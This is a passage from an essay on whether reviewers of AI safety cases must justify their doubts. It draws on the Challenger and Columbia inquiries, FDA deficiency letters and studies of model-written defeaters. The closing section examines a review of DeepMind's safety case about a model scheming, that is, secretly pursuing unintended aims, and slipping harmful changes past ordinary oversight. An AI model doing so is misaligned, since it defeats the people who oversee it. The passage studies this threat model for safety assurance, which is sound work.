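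Someone who favours required reasons could say that a good record is a reason, and so is a probability with some evidence behind it. That seems right, and it narrows the disagreement a good deal, because almost every sound doubt then has some ground that the reviewer or the company could state, even if it is only "this person is usually right about tests". But reviewers often can't say where the fault is, and a rule requiring them to would exclude the doubt about RSA-2048 along with the lazy ones. A rule that accepted any honest ground would exclude much less. It would still exclude the doubts of a newcomer with good judgement and no record, and most reviewers are still newcomers because safety cases for frontier AI are so new.

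## Does asking for reasons shift the burden of proof?

Even a rule that accepted any honest ground for doubt could shift the burden of proof in practice. A reviewer gives a reason, the developer asks for data, and after a few rounds the reviewer is trying to prove that the system is dangerous. Two inquiries into space shuttle accidents, the loss of Challenger in 1986 and of Columbia in 2003, describe this shift in unusual detail. NASA, the US space agency, normally expected its contractors to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, much as a developer has to show that a model is safe. In both cases, engineers who had doubts were instead expected to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

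### The night before Challenger

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments, with two rubber O-rings in each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reproduces testimony about the engineers' conference call with NASA that evening.

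The engineers' main evidence came from the coldest earlier flight, a year before, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). After that flight, inspectors found jet-black grease between the two rings on both boosters, which meant gas had got past the first ring. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, explained how cold could cause this. Cold rubber is harder, so sealing the gap would be like filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. The first ring would take longer to seal, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the second ring to work. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

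This doubt came with reasons. They covered the part, the mechanism and the conditions, which would have been enough to fill in most of a defeater card.

Someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. When asked again for data, he said he had only what he had already shown. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get measurements of how well the rubber sprang back.

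George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing its crew of seven.

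Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly. He said he realised only days afterwards that the roles had switched that evening. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Boisjoly likewise felt that NASA wanted proof that the launch was unsafe.

NASA's Mulloy, however, denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, maintained that the discussion had been "thorough and professional". NASA officials said they had rejected the first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

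Thiokol reversed its recommendation against launching even though NASA had no rule requiring proof of danger. Hardy said on the call that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation. Allowing reviewers to object without giving reasons does little to help a reviewer who can be talked out of objecting.

### What the engineers could not have proved

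The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, explained what was wrong with asking for proof that the seals would fail. One joint failed on the day and five held, so an engineer who had "proved" that the cold would make every seal fail would have been wrong.

A launch can be far too dangerous even when each part will probably work. If each of six joints has a 5 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is about 26 per cent. Yet anyone who predicted that a particular joint would fail would be wrong 19 times in 20. Similarly, an AI model that rarely helps attackers may still be unsafe to release to millions of people, and a reviewer might test it for a week without seeing it help one.

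The Commission made an explicit finding about the burden of proof when it examined a different problem, the ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carries the crew), could not predict where the ice would go at ignition. One of its vice-presidents told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. The Commission found that NASA appeared to be making Rockwell prove that the launch was unsafe.

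But the Commission also found Rockwell's position ambiguous. NASA's director of shuttle engineering said it hadn't sounded like one of Rockwell's usual objections, and Rockwell raised nothing further after the meeting. The ice played no part in the accident, but the episode shows that a reviewer who says only "we can't assure you" may leave the decision-maker unsure whether the reviewer objects. Asking what Rockwell meant, and whether it opposed the launch, would have helped Rockwell as much as NASA.

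### Columbia and the missing pictures

Seventeen years later, Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries, heard "echoes" of Challenger in the evidence about Columbia (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, *Report Volume I*, 2003). About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit its left wing. According to NASA (2013), the piece was 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide, and was moving at more than 400 miles an hour relative to the shuttle. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage.

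The engineers analysing the strike on the space shuttle Columbia wanted pictures of its wing in orbit, which the US military might have been able to take. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests in the first six days of the flight. On the seventh day, military staff started working out how to take the pictures, and NASA called them off within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none of them knew of one, but she had not asked the engineers analysing the strike.

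Those engineers had heard that managers would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked what this meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they wanted for assessing it. The Board found that managers had reversed the usual requirement by making engineers produce evidence that the shuttle was unsafe. Rodney Rocha, who had sent one of the requests, wrote an e-mail describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads. The foam had breached the wing's heat protection, and Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

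These engineers asked for much less than Boisjoly had. They only wanted to look for damage, which would have required some manoeuvring and a pause in the crew's experiments. It would have been reasonable to grant that with a weaker case than a request to cancel a launch would need. According to one set of notes, Ham said that nobody could do anything about damage even if they saw it. NASA later studied this for the Board and judged that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but feasible if managers had known of the damage before the seventh day of the flight.

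The engineers also explained too little. A computer model had predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the wing's protective tiles. The team decided from experience that the real damage would be less, though the model's test data covered nothing as large as this foam. They told managers on 24 January that the strike posed no danger to the flight, and neither group examined the assumptions behind that conclusion. The Board thought the team should have presented a range of uncertainty and managers should have demanded one. In its report, the Board therefore criticises managers both for wanting proof of danger and for asking too few questions.

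### Other explanations

The Challenger engineers gave their reasons for more than two hours, so the case is a poor argument for no longer asking for reasons. At least two other factors may explain why they failed to stop the launch.

One explanation is how the engineers presented the data. Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying information, criticized them for never plotting damage against temperature for every flight on one chart. The argument on the call was largely about two flights, one cold and one warm. Both had leaked, so temperature looked unimportant. The flights with no damage also mattered, because they showed how seldom the seals were damaged in warm weather. If Tufte is right, the engineers needed help explaining their doubt. However, they had heard the forecast only that afternoon, and some of their charts were handwritten. A reviewer who gets only a few hours to prepare will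 usually explain a doubt badly.

The other is that NASA had gradually got used to warning signs, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". After O-ring damage on a flight in 1985, NASA placed a formal restriction on later launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight. Foam had also fallen off the shuttle many times. When a piece hit a booster in October 2002, NASA for the first time classified that kind of foam loss as less serious than an "in-flight anomaly", and it let the next shuttle fly before dealing with the problem.

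Van Laar and Krabbe allow a developer to demand reasons from a critic who reopens something both sides had accepted. Thiokol had accepted flying with some O-ring damage, and one of Boisjoly's own charts set out why, so NASA could fairly ask what had changed. Boisjoly answered that the earlier agreement rested on flights at 53°F or warmer. It was then up to the people who wanted to launch to show that the old reasoning still held at 26°F.

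These explanations don't exclude a shift in the burden of proof. A poor chart does more damage when the engineer is expected to prove a danger, and people who are used to a fault are likely to demand stronger evidence from anyone who objects to it. But two accidents don't show how often the shift happens. NASA's managers could have overruled engineers who couldn't prove their point before a hundred safe flights, and no presidential commission would have investigated. The two inquiries established that the shift can happen within hours, even in an organisation whose stated practice is to require proof of safety.

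### Written rules for dissent

After Columbia, NASA set up Technical Authorities, senior specialists in engineering, safety and health who oversee projects independently of the people running them. They also manage the agency's dissent procedure. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against the agency's interests and important enough for higher managers to review.

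In guidance from about 2008, NASA required dissenters to give reasons, but not to show that an accident would happen. The procedure was then called "dissenting opinion". NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* required dissenters to be competent on the subject and to state the basis for their concern, and its *Dissenting Opinion Process* called the procedure a "fact based process". Where appropriate, a memorandum went to the next level of management after a representative of each view had approved it. Managers had to record their decision and give it to the dissenter, who could appeal as far as the head of NASA.

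A procedure like this would have addressed one of the worst failures before Challenger. Reinartz decided not to pass Thiokol's objections up to the next level of management, and the four top officials the Commission asked had not heard of them. One of them, the launch director, said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. A jointly approved memorandum would also have made it harder for Mulloy to report, as he did the next morning, that the matter was resolved.

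It would have been less help to an engineer who had given up. At the end of the call, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly felt he had already done all he could. Rocha, too, could have gone further but chose not to. NASA's safety office seems to recognise the problem, since *Dissenting Opinions* tells managers to look for dissent.

A dissent does not necessarily stop the work either. NASA's definition promises a "timely review", but not that a launch will be held until the review is over. A Technical Authority has more power. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, its directions on the requirements it sets are binding, though project managers can ask for a review at a higher level. An engineer who wanted to stop a launch would therefore do best to persuade someone with that authority, which again means giving reasons.

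The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had two procedures for staff who disagree with its positions. An employee who will not sign off a draft document can file a non-concurrence, which explains the objection and gets a written response. An employee who disagrees with a position the agency has already taken can file a differing professional opinion. The opinion must describe the agency's position, the employee's view and the likely consequences of not adopting that view. A panel examines the opinion, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. Non-concurrence is the closer model for reviewing a safety case, because the objection comes before the decision.

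There is little public evidence that dissent channels change decisions. *Stifling Dissent*, a survey of US government agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found few public success stories. Successes may be less visible than failures, since a manager who changes a plan after a dissent has no reason to announce it. The survey also found that some agencies only make sure leaders hear a dissent, while others investigate it and reach a conclusion. The agencies that investigate are mostly ones where the disagreements are technical.

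NASA promises not to retaliate against dissenters, but fear of milder penalties can keep people quiet. Members of the team that analysed Columbia's foam strike told the accident investigation board that they expected ridicule from colleagues and managers if they pressed their concerns. An outside AI evaluator who depends on the developer for future work has even more reason to hold back.

### Explaining a doubt and proving it

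The two duties are easy to tell apart in theory. The table shows both for the shuttle cases and for the doubt about B, the claim that the developer tested its model at its full capability.

| Doubt | What explains it | What would prove the danger |
|---|---|---|
| The O-rings may not seal in the cold | Cold rubber seals more slowly, the coldest flight leaked badly, and no shuttle has flown below 53°F | Showing that a joint will fail at 26°F |
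| The foam may have damaged the wing | A large piece hit the wing at high speed, and nobody has seen the result | Showing that there is a hole, without a picture |
| The model may be more capable than its score | Testers gave it no web browser, and users will have one | Rerunning the tests and getting a score above the danger level |

A reviewer can fill in the whole middle column from what they already know. The last column requires experiments, and the side claiming safety usually has the equipment for them. Much of the middle column lists things that nobody knows. These unknowns are good grounds for doubting someone else's safety claim, so an open doubt can leave a claim unsupported without making it false.

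Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, made an objection of this kind while his colleagues were off the line. He could see why NASA disputed the 53°F limit, but he understood that NASA had approved the motor only for temperatures down to 40°F, and he couldn't see how anyone could accept a launch below that. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the fuel's average temperature, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel would stay warm through hours of extreme cold while other parts froze. He was asking what evidence covered the conditions in which NASA meant to fly, without predicting that the joint would fail.

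The same question can be a request to explain a doubt or a demand to prove it. Asking Boisjoly "Can you quantify that?" is fair if his answer, that nobody has the data, counts as a gap in the case for launching, but it is a demand for proof if that answer counts as a weakness in his objection. An observer could therefore tell which rule a review followed by watching what happened when a reviewer said "I don't know". If the developer then had to find out, the reviewer only had to explain the doubt.

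A company's review procedure could keep the burden of proof on the developer. Once a reviewer has given a reason for a doubt, the record would have to include whatever evidence the developer has against it, and "the reviewer did not demonstrate a problem" would not be an acceptable entry. How much support a doubt needs could also depend on what the reviewer is asking for. A plausible reason should be enough for a rerun that takes an afternoon, as it should have been for taking pictures of Columbia's wing. A long delay might need more support, but the reviewer should still not have to prove that the model is dangerous.

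The reviewer's duty does grow when the developer produces a real answer. Mulloy had one that night, because in two tests at 30°F an O-ring had sealed quickly enough under the pressure of a starting motor. An engineer who still objected would have had to explain why those tests didn't settle the matter. When Mulloy described them to the Commission, Ride asked whether the ring had been in an actual joint, and he said it had not.

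## Do required reasons make review better or faster?

Requiring reviewers to explain their doubts may not be worthwhile if it slows them down or leads them to report fewer flaws, even if the burden of proof stays with the developer. Medical device regulation provides a long public record of such a requirement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell many kinds of new device. When its reviewers find an application unconvincing, they send the company a list of "deficiencies", each requesting more information. FDA has advised its reviewers on how to write these since 2000.

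### What an FDA reviewer has to write

FDA's *Developing and Responding to Deficiencies in Accordance with the Least Burdensome Provisions* (2022) lists four things that a good deficiency contains. Here they are with the complaint about the missing web browser filled in:

1. What the company submitted: "The test report gives a score of 12 out of 40. The model had a command line."
2. A specific problem with it: "Users will also have a web browser."
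3. The basis for the objection: "With a browser the model might reach the danger level of 20, so the score does not show that the developer tested it at full strength."
4. What the company should do: "Rerun the tasks with a browser, or explain why it would make no difference."

The third item matters most. It requires reviewers to say how the problem affects the decision, and to cite the relevant part of a rule, guidance document or standard if there is one. If there isn't, they still have to explain the scientific issue. Reviewers of AI safety cases would often have to do this, because the field has few settled standards.

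An FDA reviewer can cite missing information as a problem because it leaves FDA unsure how the benefits compare with the risks, without having to show that the device is dangerous. So a reviewer who is only puzzled by B could write, "The report does not list the model's tools, and without a list we cannot tell whether 12 is its full ability." NASA's managers wanted much more than that from Boisjoly. But a reviewer who believes that a case fails somewhere, and can't say where, would have trouble with the second and fourth items.

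The reviewer owes more explanation when the objection would cost the company more. FDA distinguishes three grades:

| Grade | What it means | How FDA handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Major deficiency | FDA cannot approve the device until the company resolves it | A formal letter, which puts the application on hold |
| Minor deficiency | The company has to fix it, but can do so easily | Usually a phone call or e-mail |
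| Additional consideration | A suggestion that should not affect approval | The company need not reply |

Before a letter goes out, a supervisor checks that each deficiency has all four elements and bears on the decision. The supervisor also checks whether each request is still appropriate in light of the whole list. The letter lists the most serious objections first. The company can then supply the requested information, offer something else that would settle the point, or argue that the point doesn't affect the decision.

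A board reviewing an AI safety case could copy most of this fairly easily. The grades would be particularly useful because a reviewer could ask a simple question without writing a formal objection or appearing to try to stop the release.

### Two decades of partial compliance

FDA took on the duty gradually. In 1997 Congress told it to consider the least burdensome way for companies to prove their case. FDA issued its first guidance on deficiencies, *Suggested Format for Developing and Responding to Deficiencies* (2000), in November of that year. It revised the guidance in 2017 and 2022, and the guidance is still a recommendation that does not legally bind FDA.

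The stronger pressure came from the companies, which pay FDA fees and negotiate with it every few years over what they get in return. *MDUFA V* (Mezher, 2021) describes one round of these talks. The companies cited audits in which FDA's own quality staff found a stated basis for only 25 per cent of deficiencies in fiscal year 2019 and 50 per cent in 2020. They believed FDA had promised a basis for every deficiency. FDA replied that 100 per cent was an aspiration, that reaching it would require more resources, and that the auditors had applied a higher standard than the one FDA had agreed to.

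The next agreement therefore set numerical goals for the share of deficiencies with a stated basis. The goal was 75 per cent for 2023, rising to 95 per cent by 2027, according to *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a guide by the consultancy Innolitics. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that 87 per cent of deficiencies in letters sent in the 2024 fiscal year had a stated basis, against a goal of 80 per cent. FDA's draft commitments for 2028 to 2032 set the goal at 95 per cent every year.

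Some of the rise from 25 to 87 per cent in five years is probably real improvement. But FDA changed the guidance that defines a stated basis, and it had already complained that the earlier auditors were too strict, so some of the rise may come from a different way of counting. The auditors also work for the part of FDA that reviews devices, though they are separate from the reviewers.

A score of 87 per cent is also less impressive to a company. Suppose a letter lists ten deficiencies and each has an 87 per cent chance of being properly explained, independently of the others. Only about 25 per cent of such letters would explain all ten. At 95 per cent, about 60 per cent would. The true shares are probably higher, because some reviewers explain nearly everything and others very little, but many companies will still have had to guess what at least one objection meant.

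This history suggests that a written rule is not enough. FDA's reviewers are salaried staff with supervisors, training and a standard format, yet nearly twenty years after the first guidance they still left out the basis half the time. Compliance was much higher once FDA had agreed to numerical targets and yearly audits. An AI company that asks outside reviewers for reasons but never checks for them should expect to get them only some of the time.

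### Did reviews get faster?

A clear objection should save time, because the company can answer it properly on the first attempt. The companies made this argument in 2021. FDA thought the discussion of citations might distract from a better way to save time, which was for companies to submit applications good enough to need no deficiency letter.

FDA's record against its own deadlines doesn't settle this. It decides nearly all applications on time, but the clock stops while the company prepares its answer to a letter, which is exactly when a confusing objection would do the damage. The better measure is the total time from application to decision, for which FDA and the companies share a target. For devices similar to ones already on sale, which make up most of the applications, the results look like this:

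| Applications received in | Target for average total time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 fiscal year | 128 days | Met |
| 2024 fiscal year | 124 days | Missed |
| 2025 fiscal year | 112 days | Too early to tell in September 2025 |

So FDA missed its target for total time in the same year that it comfortably beat its target for giving reasons. That doesn't mean reviews became slower, since the total time target had also become harder. If the average had fallen from 127 days to 125, FDA would have met the earlier target and missed the later one. But there is no sign of the large time saving companies might have hoped for. RAPS's *MDUFA VI draft commitment letter details enhancements performance goals*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the draft target for 2028 to 2032 starts again at 128 days and returns to 112 only by 2032. If explaining deficiencies had made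 reviews much faster, FDA and industry probably wouldn't have gone back to the older, slower target.

Explanations haven't made objections rare. By the end of September 2024, FDA's reviewers had finished their first full look at 2,711 of that year's applications for these devices and had asked for more information on 1,834 (68 per cent), according to FDA's report for that year. Twelve months later, the corresponding figures were 1,976 out of 2,989 (66 per cent). Companies still submit many applications that reviewers find incomplete, even with years of explained objections to learn from. These figures can't show the effect of introducing the duty to give reasons, because most letters already gave reasons by then.

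Too much else changed to isolate the effect of giving reasons. FDA finished reorganising its device reviewers in September 2019, and the pandemic strained them soon afterwards. FDA and the companies introduced electronic application templates. FDA hired 42 people under the agreement in 2024 and 79 in 2025, when a federal hiring freeze kept it just short of its goal of 83. Any of these changes could have moved the average more than giving better reasons in letters would.

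Explanations also take reviewers' time. If each of those 1,976 requests contained ten deficiencies, and each deficiency took an extra half-hour to explain, reviewers would spend nearly 10,000 more hours a year, or the work of five or six people. A company that runs the wrong laboratory test because it misunderstood a letter could easily lose weeks, so the explanations may well be worth the time. But the reviewer does the extra work and the company benefits, which helps to explain why the companies pressed for reasons and FDA asked for money.

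Requiring reasons could work better for frontier AI than for medical devices. Device companies can look at thousands of earlier applications to work out what a terse objection probably means, whereas an AI developer has very few precedents. There are also far fewer AI safety cases than devices, so spending half an hour on each objection would add little work overall. On the other hand, an FDA letter stops the application until the company answers it, and most outside evaluators of AI have no such power. A developer in a hurry may find it quicker to ignore a well-explained objection than to answer it.

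### The doubts that nobody sent

It is harder to judge whether reasons make reviews better than whether they make them faster. FDA's auditors check whether deficiencies have a stated basis, but the share that do doesn't measure how many of the objections were right. It also leaves out the doubts that reviewers dropped because they couldn't explain them.

Supporters and opponents of required reasons disagree mainly about those dropped doubts. If a supervisor removes ten vague objections and all are groundless, the requirement has saved everybody time. If one of them concerned a real fault, the letter looks the same and explains the same share of its objections. FDA plans to survey the companies that receive its letters, which should show whether they find the explanations clear. But a company can't report an objection it never received, and would have no reason to complain that it was dropped.

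The draft commitments contain another rule that could suppress doubts. For most device applications, FDA would have to raise all its deficiencies after one complete review. Any it raised later would have to concern the company's reply, unless FDA concluded, with managers' agreement, that it had missed an important new issue. This is fair to the company, which otherwise wouldn't know when it had finished, and it resembles van Laar and Krabbe's view that a critic who reopens a settled point owes more of an explanation. But a reviewer who feels uneasy in the first month might not work out why until the third, when the rule might exclude the objection. A board that adopted the rule for AI could reduce this problem by letting reviewers register an unexplained doubt in the first round, so that a later explanation would not count as a new objection.

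Researchers could learn more about the quality of reviews from a fairly simple trial than from another audit. They could plant ten flaws in a safety case and give copies to two groups of reviewers with similar experience. One group could submit any doubt, while the other could submit only doubts that named a part of the case and gave a reason. The researchers would count how many planted flaws each group caught, how many false alarms it raised, and how long a team took to investigate all its doubts. If both groups caught eight flaws but the first raised three times as many false alarms, the requirement would look very good. If the second group caught only five, the shorter list of doubts would probably not be worth missing three more flaws in the case for a dangerous model.

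A trial's result would depend on which flaws the researchers planted. Reviewers can usually explain a flaw like a missing browser once they notice it, but a subtle gap between hacking exercises and real attacks is harder to put into words. A trial that used only obvious flaws would therefore favour the requirement.

### When a language model can write the reasons

Requiring reasons has worked as a filter partly because giving them took effort. Someone who merely disliked a company would have had to study its safety case before writing a plausible objection to part of it. With a language model, this now takes very little effort.

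The early studies used models that are now long out of date. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023) asked an OpenAI model 22 questions about a notation for writing safety arguments and the defeaters that attack them. Two experts marked each answer from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model did best on questions about how the parts of an argument fit together (about 1.1) and worst on questions about what the parts mean (about 1.8). The questions tested its knowledge of the notation, not its ability to find flaws in a real case. Still, the results suggest that a model could write objections in the required form well before anyone had reason to trust their content.

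Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, went further and asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for objections to real safety cases. Gohar later led the work on defeater cards. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time from two cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a small drone's battery. People had already written 123 objections, or defeaters, to these claims. The model fully reproduced more than half of them and partly reproduced more than a third. It missed 17, or about 14 per cent, although it had been given no background on either system.

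The researchers had not asked for reasons, but the model gave some anyway. Where a human analyst had written only "Unless there are incorrect readings", the model suggested that badly calibrated sensors might give inaccurate readings. Here the human's objection was closer to a bare doubt than the model's. The model also proposed five new defeaters for the drone that the researchers thought reasonable. One was outside interference, such as birds attacking the drone, which does happen.

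The study is much weaker evidence about false alarms. Gohar and Lutz say some of the model's objections were redundant or far-fetched, such as defeaters about budget constraints, but they don't report how many. A model that produced fifty objections to every claim would match most of the objections people raised, but an engineer would have to read all fifty. The researchers also judged the matches themselves, although two of them did so independently and mostly agreed.

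Across the 17 misses, the model struggled when the human objection challenged an assumption that the claim took for granted. According to one claim about the collider, a safety system would respond to the loss of a particular radio-frequency signal. A human analyst had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might fool the system, but the model never questioned the choice. Newer models may well do better, but if they share any of this weakness, a company that relied on model-written objections would miss some of the flaws that experienced people are most likely to sense before they can explain them.

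Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, reported on a more careful evaluation, with the useful feature that it checked the quality of the reasons. Three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters written by a language model, and eight practitioners used the method while developing safety cases. The main results were:

- About 52 per cent of the model's defeaters gave concrete information on what was wrong, where, and why it mattered.
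- About 5 per cent were beyond repair, because they were irrelevant or made no sense.
- The practitioners added about 32 per cent to their safety cases.
- People found some defeaters that the model missed (about 23 per cent), and the model found some that people missed (about 30 per cent).

Viger compares two objections to the safety case for a car's adaptive cruise control. The first is that there might be "an unconsidered factor somewhere". The second is that the case doesn't account for incorrect inputs from the sensors, so a particular claim about the tests may be false. Viger treats only the second as informative, but adds that an objection can be informative without being useful.

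On these figures, a rule requiring all three pieces of information would have rejected nearly half of the model's defeaters, but for being incomplete, not for being mistaken, and anybody could ask the model to fill in what was missing. The practitioners were stricter and kept only a third. The defeaters they kept weren't necessarily right, because an engineer adds a defeater when it deserves an answer, and the answer may be reassuring.

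The evidence comes from people with an interest in the method. Viger helped to develop it, and Critical Systems Labs, one of the collaborating firms, has built it into its safety-case software. The sample of eight practitioners is also very small. They were improving their own cases, so they had good reason to ignore bad suggestions. A reviewer who wanted to delay a rival's release would have a reason to multiply them.

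### What a plausible reason is still worth

Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless here, because an invented objection creates false doubt rather than false confidence. The worst result would be too much caution. The argument is reasonable for a handful of suggestions but not for hundreds, because investigating false doubts leaves people less time for true ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer working alone writes 10 reasoned doubts in a week, and 5 of them are right. With a model's help, the reviewer submits 200, of which 15 are right. The longer list contains ten more real flaws, which could matter a great deal. But if each doubt takes half a day to investigate, the work grows from 5 days to 100. A developer that has only 20 days, and can't tell which doubts are more likely to be right, would investigate 40 and find about 3 of the 15 flaws, compared with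 all 5 on the shorter list.

So the order in which the developer looks at the doubts matters most. Models may eventually be good at ranking doubts too, though the panel that Barrett and colleagues tried was little help. For now, requiring reasons screens out reviewers who won't make a small effort, but it does little to stop a reviewer who is motivated to raise doubts and can have a model write the reasons.

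Other requirements are harder to fake. A reviewer who reruns the 40 tasks with a browser has to get access to the model and report a score that somebody can check. A reviewer without access can still predict a result, for example that a browser will take the score past 20. A model can easily write such a prediction, but the rerun will show whether it was true, and everybody will be able to see if a reviewer gets only three out of fifty right. FDA's system adds another useful check by requiring a supervisor to read the whole list before it goes out. An evaluation organisation could similarly require a named person to vouch for each major doubt and answer questions about it.

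A company could also limit how many major doubts each reviewer may raise. This would force reviewers to choose, but it would work badly for a very poor safety case, where an honest reviewer might have thirty serious objections. A safer approach would be to let reviewers raise as many doubts as they like, ranked by importance, and to promise a full investigation of the first ten. If several of those turned out to be right, the developer would have to investigate the next ten.

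Developers also benefit when reasons take little effort to write. A company can have a model write the minor doubts it needs for the "defeater hacking" that Gohar and colleagues warn about, and draft a plausible reply to every outside objection. If both sides do this, the record will fill with fluent arguments that nobody has thought hard about, and the board will learn more from one new test result than from all of them.

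For an honest reviewer with a hunch, though, the same tools make required reasons much easier to give. Someone who can write only "I am not convinced by B" could ask a model for twenty ways B might fail, and may recognise the one that was bothering them. But they might instead choose the reason that sounds best. The developer would then fix the wrong thing, and the reviewer, still worried, would have to find another reason or keep quiet. A reviewer who isn't sure should be able to say, "This is my best guess at what is wrong, and I would still be uneasy if you ruled it out."

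## What reviewers of AI developers have been able to say

Even a willing reviewer may be unable to give reasons for a doubt without seeing the developer's records. By late 2026, outsiders had published several reviews of AI developers' safety arguments, and their access had varied widely. The team that reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case worked almost entirely from a published paper. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read unredacted versions of Anthropic's reports and could ask Anthropic's staff questions.

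### Reviewing DeepMind from the outside

In a safety case published in 2025, DeepMind claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument into two parts. First, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and "situational awareness", an understanding of what it is and where it is operating. Second, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tasks that DeepMind designed to test for them.

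The second part holds if a model lacks either ability, so even if the stealth tests were worthless, DeepMind could still rely on the tests of situational awareness. The first part has no such back-up. If a model could do severe harm with neither ability, the test results wouldn't matter.

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, and some of them had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the body of the paper records no reply.

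Sorted by how much they gave DeepMind to work with, the main objections were:

| Degree of doubt | Objections |
|---|---|
| "I am not convinced" | None |
| "I am not convinced by this part" | None |
| A part may fail, for a stated reason | DeepMind doesn't define severe harm or describe the system and its users; the tests say little about real use |
| A doubt with evidence or a full counter-argument | Two industrial accidents that contradict a premise; three counter-cases |

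The reviewers complained that DeepMind hadn't clearly defined basic terms. In earlier work DeepMind had described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and had left it to society to decide which harms qualify. The reviewers needed a more definite threshold, so they chose their own of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind also didn't explain whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run Search, Android and Chrome.

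The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as a research exercise. They judged it as though a deployment decision depended on it. If it was only a research exercise, many of its gaps are easier to excuse.

The reviewers' most specific objection concerned human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at avoiding detection, and that the same would be true of an AI. The reviewers cited two accidents in which a bad change got through ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code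 that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

The reviewers' objection is good but a little overstated. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of their own $1 billion threshold, and neither accident might count as severe under DeepMind's looser definition. Both were also honest mistakes, so they show that ordinary checks can miss a harmful change, but not how often a model could get one past those checks on purpose. Even if stealth were unnecessary, DeepMind could still argue that Gemini lacked situational awareness, though the reviewers thought that half of its case was weak too. The papers DeepMind cited supported the claims that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that severe harm requires the "basic" level DeepMind had chosen.

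Two people graded the test results on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. For both abilities, the results moderately confirmed that the model does poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacks the ability in real use. The graders found that grading helped them think about the evidence, though they didn't find the grades themselves directly useful.

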